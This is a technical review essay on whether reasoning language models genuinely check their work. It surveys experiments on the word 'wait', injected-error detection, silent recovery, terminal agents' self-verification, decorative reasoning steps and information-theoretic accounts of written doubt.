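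Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't write "wait", on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". They then applied 400 steps of reinforcement learning, which they had predicted would make the word more frequent. Instead, its rate fell from 7.52 per 1,000 tokens to no occurrences in more than 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

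Length could have explained this. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the 3,072-token limit and so earned no reward, which pushed the model to write less. The average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked mainly at the responses that finished. They also tried seeding with only 64 traces.

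| Seed traces | Token limit | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3,072 | 7.52 | 0 |
| 64 | 3,072 | 1.60 | Under 0.01 |
| 512 | 8,192 (finished responses only) | 7.45 | Under 0.01 |

"Wait" disappeared every time, so the shorter limit wasn't the cause. Another version replaced "Wait," in the traces with the neutral "Next,". Reinforcement learning removed most of those too but kept about 12%, which suggests that it acted against "wait" in particular and not just against any planted opener.

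The seed traces were short and correct, and "Next," could be used in the same places as the planted "Wait,", so few of the "Wait,"s can have led to an important correction. In OLMo 3, the word came with full thinking traces, where it sometimes opened a useful check. This difference could help explain why training removed the planted word but made "Wait," more common in OLMo 3, though the models and training recipes also differ.

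### How useless checks could survive

Training can erase a word this thoroughly, yet models keep checks that achieve nothing. One argument is that these checks are vestigial, like an organ that evolution never removed after it lost its function. "Vestigial reasoning" is reasoning that coincided with success at some point in training and remained even though it no longer helps or never did.

The argument depends on the fact that a useless check can earn as much credit as a useful one. In GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, every token in attempt i gets the same credit:

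Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at the problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a right attempt gets 1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58.

If a useless check is equally common in right and wrong attempts, these credits cancel out, and training does not directly strengthen or remove it. Training strengthens the check if it is more common in right attempts, perhaps because careful attempts contain both useful and useless checks. Kou and colleagues compare such habits to B. F. Skinner's superstitious pigeons, which repeated whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived.

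A model can also keep a check it no longer needs. Early in training, it may need to recheck long additions because it often makes carrying errors. Later it adds correctly the first time, but attempts that include the recheck still reach the right answer and earn the reward. Unless training limits or penalises length, nothing pushes the model to drop the recheck.

A flaw in GRPO may encourage long, fruitless checking. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual version divides each attempt's contribution by its length. In the example above, a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens incurs a penalty of 0.00058 per token, but one of 10,000 tokens incurs only a tenth of that. Wrong responses therefore tend to grow during training. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a related one by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped getting steadily longer.

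The argument explains how useless checks could survive, but the evidence that they do is mixed. OLMo 3's remark that "2 is 2/1" looks like a leftover. But training removed the planted "Wait," within 400 steps, even with the longer limit, though it should have been especially likely to survive. Kou and colleagues also predicted that "wait" would become less connected with errors as OLMo 3's training went on, and their test with planted errors showed the opposite.

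### What the word's history leaves unexplained

A word's origin in training text doesn't explain why a model writes it at one point and not another. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest the timing matters a great deal. They let the base model write most of each response but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered about 90% of the trained model's accuracy gain. In one successful response, the base model added 404 and 405 to get 809, and then the trained model's token, "Wait", led to a check for double counting.

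Zhang and colleagues then tried inserting "Wait" by simple rules, without consulting the trained model. One rule inserted it whenever the base model began a new section heading right after a formula. This lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, whereas the trained model, which often wrote "wait", scored 19.3%. They suggest that reinforcement learning may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong. But words like "wait" made up only about 2% of the borrowed tokens in the successful responses they examined, and most of the others were ordinary changes of wording. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that inserting "Wait" mechanically doesn't help than that the trained model can detect its own failures.

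*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) draws a similar distinction for reasoning mechanisms. It reports experiments that steered base models to behave like reasoning models. When the reasoning model had been trained only by reinforcement learning, steering about 5–12% of the base model's tokens recovered most of the difference in performance between the two. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation can teach new ones.

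A defender of the habit view can answer that a model also learns timing from text. Training on traces teaches the model how likely "wait" is after each passage, not just how common it is overall. If the teacher tended to write "wait" after a suspicious result, the student has to recognise suspicious results to predict the word well.

This is a good answer, but it removes much of the disagreement between the two views. A student that learned this way would have an internal signal of trouble, or would use one it already had, as Ward and colleagues' work on directions in base models suggests. The views differ only if the student learned simpler cues, such as writing "wait" after any boxed answer whether or not it looked wrong.

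How often a model writes "wait" over the course of training is also an unreliable measure of how often it checks its work. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) notes that the model in *Logic-RL* corrected itself in complex ways without R1-Zero's "wait, wait" tone. Kou and colleagues' 17 runs therefore show that reinforcement learning rarely taught those models to write "wait", and that large gains in accuracy don't require the word, but not that it failed to teach them to check.

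Most of this evidence is observational. The models that Kou and colleagues compared differ in data and training recipe as well as in whether they learned from traces. The planting experiment is an exception, and it showed that the text was the cause in one small model. The version trained with "Wait," in its traces learned to use the word, while a version trained on the same traces with that opener deleted barely wrote it.

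All the reinforcement learning runs in the study used English mathematics problems, rewards for final answers, and models with at most 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero is far larger, with 671 billion. Kou and colleagues also mention a zero-RL project with a trillion-parameter model. Its developers report that self-verification emerged, but they don't report how often the base model already wrote "wait".

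## Whether bursts follow real mistakes

Mistakes make self-checking more likely, at least when researchers plant them. But models also check a lot of correct work, and they seem much worse at noticing their own mistakes than planted ones.

A model that writes "wait" because it senses failure should do so more often after a mistake, while one that writes it out of habit should do so nearly as often after correct text. Rezazadeh and Davoodi found more bursts in wrong traces, but those traces came disproportionately from harder problems. A fairer test keeps the problem and the surrounding text the same and changes only whether there is an error.

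### The injected-error test

Kou and colleagues ran such a test on OLMo 3. For each problem, they took some correct steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue from both versions and recorded whether a revision marker, such as "wait", appeared within two sentences. In an invented example, one version ends with "12 × 4 = 48" and the other with "12 × 4 = 46". A "wait" after 46 counts as a hit, and one after 48 counts as a false alarm.

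The hit rate (HR) is the share of wrong versions after which the model writes a marker, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the same share for correct versions. Two standard measures combine them:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker separates wrong steps from correct ones, and is 0 if the model writes it equally often after both. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall bias against writing the marker. It is 0 when the rate of missed errors equals the rate of false alarms, positive when the miss rate is higher, and negative when the false-alarm rate is higher.

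For "wait" alone, the base model had a hit rate of 47.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9%. The z values are −0.073 and −0.845, so d′ is −0.073 + 0.845, or about 0.77, and c is half of 0.918, or about 0.46. The table compares these results with those of the same model after zero-RL.

| OLMo 3, "wait" alone | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
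| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Kou and colleagues describe the trained model's "wait" as a more sensitive but more liberal alarm. "Liberal" means that the model writes it more readily. Lowering the threshold alone would have made "wait" more common after both errors and correct steps, and left d′ at 0.77. With the new criterion of 0.01, "wait" would have followed about 65% of the errors and 35% of the correct steps. The actual figures were 74% and 25%, so the model also became better at telling errors from correct steps.

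Even so, most of the trained model's "wait"s would follow correct steps, because most steps are correct. Suppose one step in twenty contains an error. In 1,000 steps, the model would write "wait" after about 37 of the 50 wrong steps and about 241 of the 950 correct ones, so only 13% of the checks would follow an error. This helps explain why Long and colleagues found that most rechecks repair nothing, even if errors help trigger them.

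Even the base model wrote "wait" 2.4 times as often after an error, which is evidence against the simplest habit view but doesn't show where the model learned to do so. In the OLMo 3 Think models, Kou and colleagues counted any revision marker, a wider set that includes "but" and "however". After fine-tuning and preference tuning but before reinforcement learning, d′ was already 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.97 for the 32-billion one. Reinforcement learning changed these figures only a little, to 1.02 and 0.86. By the same count, the OLMo 3 base model started at 0.57 and reached 1.09 after zero-RL. A model can apparently learn much of this sensitivity from text.

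The test also doesn't show what inside the model causes the checking. It doesn't measure anything like the value axis, and a planted error is text the model would rarely have written itself. That oddness alone might prompt a check, much as random noise in the activations did in Ward and colleagues' experiments. The test counts a single marker, which may or may not begin a burst, and doesn't measure whether the model fixed the error.

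### Recovering without a word

Models can also answer correctly after a planted error without visibly correcting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write reasoning with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, then placed this reasoning at the start of the thinking block. Four models continued the reasoning and gave an answer. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 carried the error through to a conclusion of $20 in its thinking block, then gave the correct answer of $18 after the block ended.

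On primary-school problems, the three R1-distilled models usually recovered silently, reaching the right answer without correcting the error in the corrupted trace. They gave the right answer in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error within the trace in under 6%. Qwen3-4B more often recovered openly, doing so in 42.7% of cases and recovering silently in 20.1%. On the harder MATH500 problems, it recovered openly in 81.9% of cases.

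Phan and colleagues found the same pattern on new, unpublished problems. It also persisted when they hid the question from the model, and when they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". These results make it less likely that the distilled models had memorised the answers, or had ignored the trace and solved the problem again.

The researchers conclude that the models detect the error internally. They compared activations during answers that followed corrupted traces with activations during answers that followed correct ones. The resulting direction most strongly promotes the word "Wait" in the 32-billion-parameter model and "wrongly" in Qwen3-4B. Steering along this direction also improved error detection. If this is a sense of error, it isn't enough to produce a burst, because these models usually finished thinking without a correction.

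The two studies count different things, so the rate of under 6% does not necessarily contradict OLMo 3's hit rate of 74%. Kou and colleagues count a "wait" followed by a fruitless check as a hit, whereas Phan and colleagues count an open correction only if the trace reaches the right conclusion. The studies also differ in the models they use and the positions of the errors.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that an ordinary model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, also rarely acknowledged errors in its reasoning. They took traces that had led to correct answers, altered one step, cut off the rest, and had the model continue. On primary-school maths problems, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases, openly corrected itself in 1.6%, and followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9%. These problems are probably easy enough for the model to bypass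 the altered step without detecting the error.

On harder tasks, it followed the error much more often, in 22.3% of cases on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of error also varied. The primary-school problems had altered numbers or operations, while the others had conceptual errors, such as a reversed conclusion or a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

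Jia and Mu added the missing combinations of error type and task difficulty to separate their effects. Conceptual errors on primary-school problems led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors on hard multistep arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. In their statistical model, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. Results from easy sums are therefore a poor guide to what happens on problems that are hard for a model.

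Reasoning training helped. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 followed planted errors consistently less often, and the main judge also found that it openly corrected more of them. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning, although this model learned by imitating R1's traces.

The figures for following an error are much more reliable than those for open correction. Changing the judge's instructions raised the share of Gemma's successful recoveries labelled silent from 4% to 89%. Where human annotators disagreed with the main judge, they mostly labelled its "corrections" as silent recoveries, so open correction was probably even rarer than the main figures suggest.

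### Checks that miss the mistake

Altering a single step leaves the rest of the reasoning sound. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead inserted whole passages of bad reasoning. Each passage either rambled without information, solved an unrelated problem, solved a slightly altered version of the question, or tackled the right question but reached a wrong answer. Passages of the last kind came from a small model's real mistakes, so they were less artificial than most planted errors.

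The main models tested were five distilled from R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked directly whether a passage was useful, most identified rambling and irrelevant reasoning with high accuracy. They identified wrong solutions much less reliably, and did worse at this than at solving the same problems from scratch.

Models could recognise a bad passage and still fail to recover from it. When Yang and colleagues put the passages inside the thinking block and let the models continue, accuracy fell for every type of passage, in the worst case by 92% of the model's original accuracy. Short irrelevant openings distracted the larger models more. After such an opening, the smallest distilled model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, though it was worse at recognising such passages.

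Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after a short irrelevant passage was inserted at the start of its reasoning. In 28, the model continued in the style of the passage. In 29, it stopped at least once to re-evaluate its reasoning, but it only checked steps within the irrelevant problem and did not identify that it was solving the wrong one. In 16 of 30 successful cases, a similar pause led the model back to the original question.

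So a check can come after a serious mistake without being a response to it. An injected-error test would count most of those 29 checks as hits if they came soon enough. Arithmetic errors suit that test because the model can find them by redoing the last line. But the model has to return to the prompt to find that it misread the question, and a habit of rechecking recent lines won't make it do that.

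Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the passage was a wrong solution or a complete solution to an altered question. The models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy in those cases. A general instruction to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

### Planted mistakes and a model's own

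Planted errors probably make models look better at detecting mistakes than they are. The clearest evidence comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to teach three small models to correct themselves on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku, using fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

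In a fifth of the training solutions, the researchers replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones. They followed each wrong step with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They did not train the model to write the wrong steps, so it practised only recognising and correcting them.

Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and checked whether the model recognised it in the next step. Some test errors came from the same generator as the training errors. Others came from an otherwise identical model trained only on correct solutions, so they were close to the model's own mistakes.

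| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Twin's errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, the models often recognized an error without fixing it. The Qwen model corrected 99% of planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the errors its twin had made. When it failed to correct its twin's errors, it repeated the original wrong step a quarter of the time. The training improved multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points across the three models. On Sudoku, two models improved by roughly 10 points and the third did not improve.

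Wu and colleagues largely ruled out the possibility that the planted errors were unrealistic. They sampled 10,000 planted versions of each wrong multiplication step from the twins, and these included the exact error in at least 95% of cases. The important difference seems to be where the errors occur. The generator often puts an error at a point where the model would have answered correctly, so the wrong number looks surprising. When a model makes its own error, the wrong number looked right to it at that point and will often still look right when it checks.

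If this also holds for large reasoning models, OLMo 3's hit rate on its own mistakes is lower than 74%. But the three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the error training used only prepared solutions. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own errors, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why the method has been better at producing self-correction.

Phan and colleagues found a similar gap when they didn't alter the reasoning models' traces. A wrong trace followed by a correct answer made up at most 1.9% of all cases, compared with at least 41% for the R1-distilled models after planted errors. The models made few mistakes on these problems, so a fairer measure counts only traces that ended in a wrong conclusion. Of those traces, 0% to 11% were followed by a correct answer. These figures leave out errors that a model caught while still thinking, so they don't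 show how often its own mistakes triggered a successful check.

### Doubt without a mistake

Theron's experiment on stated confidence used real mistakes by four ordinary models, all on problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each solution.

The models' stated confidence barely distinguished wrong steps from correct ones at the same position in a solution (AUC 0.50–0.56). When Theron had them continue from their own wrong step, they wrote a word such as "wait" or "mistake" in only 0.5–7.7% of cases. Ordinary models may lack both the habit of checking and a good enough signal to trigger it. Or they may have such a signal, but the percentages they state don't reflect it.

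Theron set the stated confidence to 10% after correct steps as well as wrong ones. In one version, Theron also prompted the models to re-examine their work if confidence fell below 50%. The table shows the share of continuations from that version that contained backtracking words.

| Model | Wrong step, own confidence | Wrong step, 10% confidence | Correct step, 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
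| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.2% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.8% | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

Written doubt made the models backtrack almost as often after correct steps as after wrong ones. Treating the last two columns as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ below 0.2 for all four models. The false alarms also lowered accuracy. After correct steps, Llama's accuracy fell from 76.2% when the written confidence was 95% to 53.4% when it was 10%.

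The instruction explains much of the backtracking here, but even without it, the lower figure made all four models backtrack more after wrong steps. If a reasoning model's internal confidence has a similar effect, the checks it triggers will follow real mistakes only to the extent that the confidence is accurate.

### Agents that run their own tests

A model working at a computer can check its work by running commands as well as by rereading its own text. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents, which are models that complete tasks by typing commands and reading the results. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times. The researchers used three LLM judges to find the point where an agent first had a complete solution, then rebuilt the files as they stood at that point and ran the official grader on them. This let them compare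 the results of each agent's checks with whether the solution was correct.

In one example, an agent filled in the gaps in a formal proof that n + m = m + n. The proof checker rejected a line, so the agent changed it and ran the checker again. The first sign of trouble came from the checker, so the agent didn't need an internal sense of failure.

| Average across the ten agents | |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.5% |
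| Wrong solutions in which the checks found an error | 61.4% |
| Correct solutions that passed the checks | 90.3% |
| Reported errors where the solution really was wrong | 92.7% |
| Passed solutions that really were correct | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

The agents checked nearly everything, so the start of a check is almost no evidence of a mistake. Finishing a solution seems to be enough to trigger one. The software that ran the agents didn't include instructions to test their work, so they probably learned to do so in training. Later repairs, however, depend on the check's result, which is one reason to ask whether verification and backtracking have separate triggers.

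When a check reported an error, it was usually right, but only 32% of the first complete solutions were correct, so an agent that reported errors at random would have been right about 68% of the time. A pass was weak evidence that a solution was correct, because most of these solutions were wrong and many of the wrong ones passed.

If a reported error counts as an alarm, the average rates give a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.5. These agents were therefore somewhat more sensitive than OLMo 3 after zero-RL, and much less inclined to report a problem. The comparison is loose because one study tests single arithmetic steps and the other tests whole solutions with help from compilers and other tools.

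Stronger agents didn't detect a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks caught 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B's caught 69.8%. GPT-5.5 probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to find. It was far better at repairing the errors it found, fixing 75.5% of them compared with Qwen3.5-9B's 23.7%.

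## Whether writing out the doubt changes the answer

Written checking corrects some answers, but most of it leaves the answer unchanged, and models usually lose little accuracy when researchers remove much of it. However, accuracy can collapse when researchers remove doubt from the text a model learns from, which weakens the case that written checking is useless.

### The first answer and the final one

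In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the first answer a model reaches with its final answer. They gave five sets of mathematics problems to eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and collected 3,427 traces from each. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then listed every line of each trace that stated a candidate answer. It could carry out a trivial last step, such as taking a remainder, but a separate program judged whether the answer was right.

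Kang and colleagues treat the text between two candidate answers as one reflection. For example, if the correct answer is 12 and a trace gives the candidates 9, 9, 12 and 12, the first reflection repeats a wrong answer, the second corrects it, and the third repeats the right answer.

Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged and that, in most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Long and colleagues similarly classed 85–95% of rechecks as confirmatory. Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens, though the averages in their appendix range from about 15% to 41%. That text raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

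These averages hide large differences between problem sets, as the results for Qwen3-8B show.

| Qwen3-8B | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Candidates per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 3.7 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 5.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 6.1 |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 6.9 |

On MATH500, the later text cut the share of wrong answers by two-thirds, from 7.8% to 2.6%. On the 2024 AIME, it removed almost none of the errors.

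Some of the apparent repairs may result from how answers were extracted from the traces. If gpt-oss-120b mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the trace would seem to recover from an error that the reasoning model never made. Human annotators accepted 94% of 426 extracted candidates.

A more important limit is that the comparison leaves out the effect of checks made before the first candidate answer. If the model writes "wait" and corrects an error before reaching that answer, the correction counts as part of the first try. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B wrote about three-quarters of its tokens before its first candidate answer.

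Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, are more pessimistic about later solutions. They split traces into a first solution and later ones, and excluded cases where both were right. In the remaining cases, later solutions corrected a wrong first one 0.9–7.1% of the time and replaced a right one with a wrong one 13.0–21.2% of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' results. Both groups ran Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, but Kang and colleagues found that its final answers were slightly better than its first ones. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues counted every later solution, including wrong ones that the model abandoned before returning to its first answer.

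They also tested whether Qwen3-8B could fix an early error when a prompt told it there was one. During the first solution, it made a real correction 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it did so less than 5% of the time. In 64.2% of cases it changed the wording but continued with the same faulty reasoning, and in 31.1% it refused to correct anything. If the same holds without a prompt, the reconsideration that clusters near the end of wrong traces comes when checking is least likely to work.

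### Why reflective training text still helps

Later reflection seems to repair little, yet models do better after training on traces full of it. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct traces in which the right answer came up more than six times, cut copies at each of the first six candidate answers, and had the original model write a final answer from there. They then fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 28 million tokens of each version.

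Models trained on traces from Qwen3-8B scored 4.05 points higher when the traces were cut at the sixth candidate answer rather than the first, even though the longer traces covered only half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3. With traces from R1, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later corrections for 1.15.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1 points.

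Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with many checks often solves the problem in several ways, so the student sees more methods. Another possibility is that students learn to check more on the way to the first answer, but the number of tokens before that answer hardly changed, which counts against this explanation.

Examples of successful correction didn't teach the student models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a corrected answer from 0% to 100%. When Qwen's current candidate answer was wrong, the chance that its next one would be right stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%, with no clear trend. For Llama, the chance stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%.

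### Banning "wait"

A more direct way to test the effect of written doubt is to stop the model from writing it. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) chose 17 words that QwQ-32B often used in its AIME traces. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "verify", but also ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any". Before the model sampled each token, their software lowered the scores of these words and their variants so far that the model would almost never produce them.

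The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the change in length.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +4.25, 30% shorter | −2.00, 16% shorter | +1.33, 31% shorter |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +6.00, 28% shorter | −0.67, 26% shorter | +3.34, 23% shorter |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.83, 13% shorter | +2.00, 16% shorter | −2.67, 14% shorter |

Many of these accuracy differences are too small to interpret. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so over five runs a 2-point change is three attempts out of 150. Some of the gains may also come from the length limit. Wang and colleagues marked a trace as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without finishing, which penalises long traces even when their reasoning is sound.

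The ban did more harm on problems with images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a small model that reasons about images, lost between 1.80 and 7.25 points on four benchmarks, and its responses became 40–60% shorter.

The ban also doesn't necessarily stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a root it had found because it was not a valid solution. The experiment shows that these models can solve mathematics problems without the usual markers, but not that they can solve them without self-checking. Skipping the thinking block was far more damaging, lowering QwQ-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 73.33% to 46.67%.

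Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise Qwen3-8B's first candidate answer and end the thinking there, which removed the checks that would have followed. This reduced token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points. *Backtracking is Decorative* found no loss of accuracy when the researchers removed the internal signal behind backtracking, although about half of the backtracking remained.

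### Steps with almost no effect on the answer

A model can write out a self-check that doesn't affect its answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step affects the answer by slightly changing the numbers in that step. They then added "The final result is" after the step and recorded the model's confidence in its original answer.

They ran this test twice for each step. In one version the earlier steps were intact, which shows whether the model needs the step. In the other, the earlier numbers were changed too, which shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer without their support. The score for a step is the average size of the two effects:

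TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

Here N is the change in confidence from altering a step with the earlier steps intact, and S is the change from altering it when the earlier steps are altered too. Suppose a model works out that 12 × 15 = 180 and then checks it as 150 + 30. Altering the check might lower the model's confidence only from 0.96 to 0.95, because the first calculation is still there. If the first calculation is altered too, altering the check might lower confidence from 0.40 to 0.10. The score is then ½ (0.01 + 0.30), or 0.155, even though the check has almost no effect while the first calculation is intact.

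Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

In a post about an earlier version of the work, Zhao and colleagues report that about 12% of self-verification steps in a Qwen-2.5 model and 21% in a Nemotron model scored below 0.005. These "aha" steps had practically no effect on the answer. They are a minority on these figures, but the threshold is very low, so a step can score above it and still matter little.

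The test makes the model answer immediately after the step, so it can't detect an effect that works through what the model would have written next. This limitation matters a lot for doubt, because "Wait, is that right?" contains no numbers to alter and no result to use. Any effect it has on the answer would come from the recalculation that follows.

Zhao and colleagues could also change whether the model used a step by steering it along the difference between the average activations for high-scoring and low-scoring steps. This could make a model use a check it had been ignoring, and so correct an earlier error. The trace can therefore contain the information needed to correct an error without the model acting on it.

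### More review, lower accuracy

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found that traces with more checking tended to do worse for most of the ten reasoning models they studied. They generated 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. Another model labelled each piece of a trace as progress or review, where review includes checking, restating and going back.

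Among traces for the same question, those with a larger share of review were usually less accurate. Because the question was held fixed, hard questions can't have created this pattern by producing both more review and more errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception on mathematics, where its traces with more review tended to be more accurate. Results were mixed on the easier mathematics problems.

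This still doesn't show that review causes errors. The error may come first, since an attempt that has gone wrong gives a model more to review. The same uncertainty applies to a result from d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026). *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* examined over a million traces from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models during reinforcement learning. It found a change of strategy in only 6.31% of them, and accuracy was typically lower in those traces.

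Feng and colleagues found that the share of a trace's steps in failed branches, which the model tried and then abandoned, predicted accuracy better than review did. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark these branches. In all ten models, traces with a smaller share were more accurate. Choosing the trace with the smallest share out of 64 attempts raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 5–13% over choosing at random.

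They then took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there with the branch left in place, deleted, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer in each case.

| | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
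| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to influence the model after it has backtracked. But some of the gain could come from their using only traces that had failed, since deleting almost any late stretch of such a trace would give the model another chance to avoid whatever went wrong. Deleting equally long stretches of sound reasoning would show how much of the gain is specific to failed branches.

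*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar problem in small models that write code. Models that saw their own failed program tended to produce nearly the same program again. Writing a reflection on the failure weakened this tendency, but it didn't beat a fresh attempt made without seeing the failure. Reflection scored 6.1 points lower than a fresh attempt with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and equally well with a 7-billion-parameter model, where it used 2.5 times as many tokens.

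So whether backtracking helps depends on what it is compared with. Leaving a bad path is presumably better than continuing on it, but a model that backtracks still has the failed attempt in its context, unlike one that starts again.

### Doubt as information

The best argument that written doubt is useful comes from Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They treat reasoning as gradually reducing the model's uncertainty about the answer. If Y is the answer and sₜ is the text up to step t, the remaining uncertainty is the entropy H(Y | sₜ). Entropy is 0 when the model is certain, and 2 bits when it gives four answers a 25% probability each.

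The model can reduce this uncertainty by calculating. But after a wrong step, more calculation along the same path may reveal almost nothing about the right answer, even if every line follows from the one before. Kim and colleagues assume that all the information the model could still gain on such a path is too little to settle the answer. The model then needs some other kind of information to leave that path.

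They propose that it can come from the model's own assessment of how its reasoning is going. They argue that this assessment has little influence on later reasoning while it exists only in the activations. Once the model writes "I'm not sure this is right", every later token can depend on it. They call putting uncertainty into words "epistemic verbalization".

They also prove a bound on how long this process takes. Suppose that whenever the uncertainty is above a target ε, the model has at least a probability p of writing something that reduces it by at least δ. The expected number of steps to reach the target is then at most

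(H₀ − ε) / (pδ)

where H₀ is the average uncertainty at the start. With 3 bits at the start, a target of 0.5, and a one-in-ten chance per step of gaining 0.25 bits, the bound is 2.5 / 0.025, or 100 steps. Occasional statements of doubt are therefore enough, provided that they are informative.

The proof depends mostly on that proviso, because it assumes, without showing, that written doubt is informative. The word "information" is also a problem, because an assessment that the model computes from the text so far can't add anything about the answer that the text didn't already imply. But working out what a text implies takes computation, and writing down the result, whether it's "this looks wrong" or an intermediate sum, saves the model from repeating that computation.

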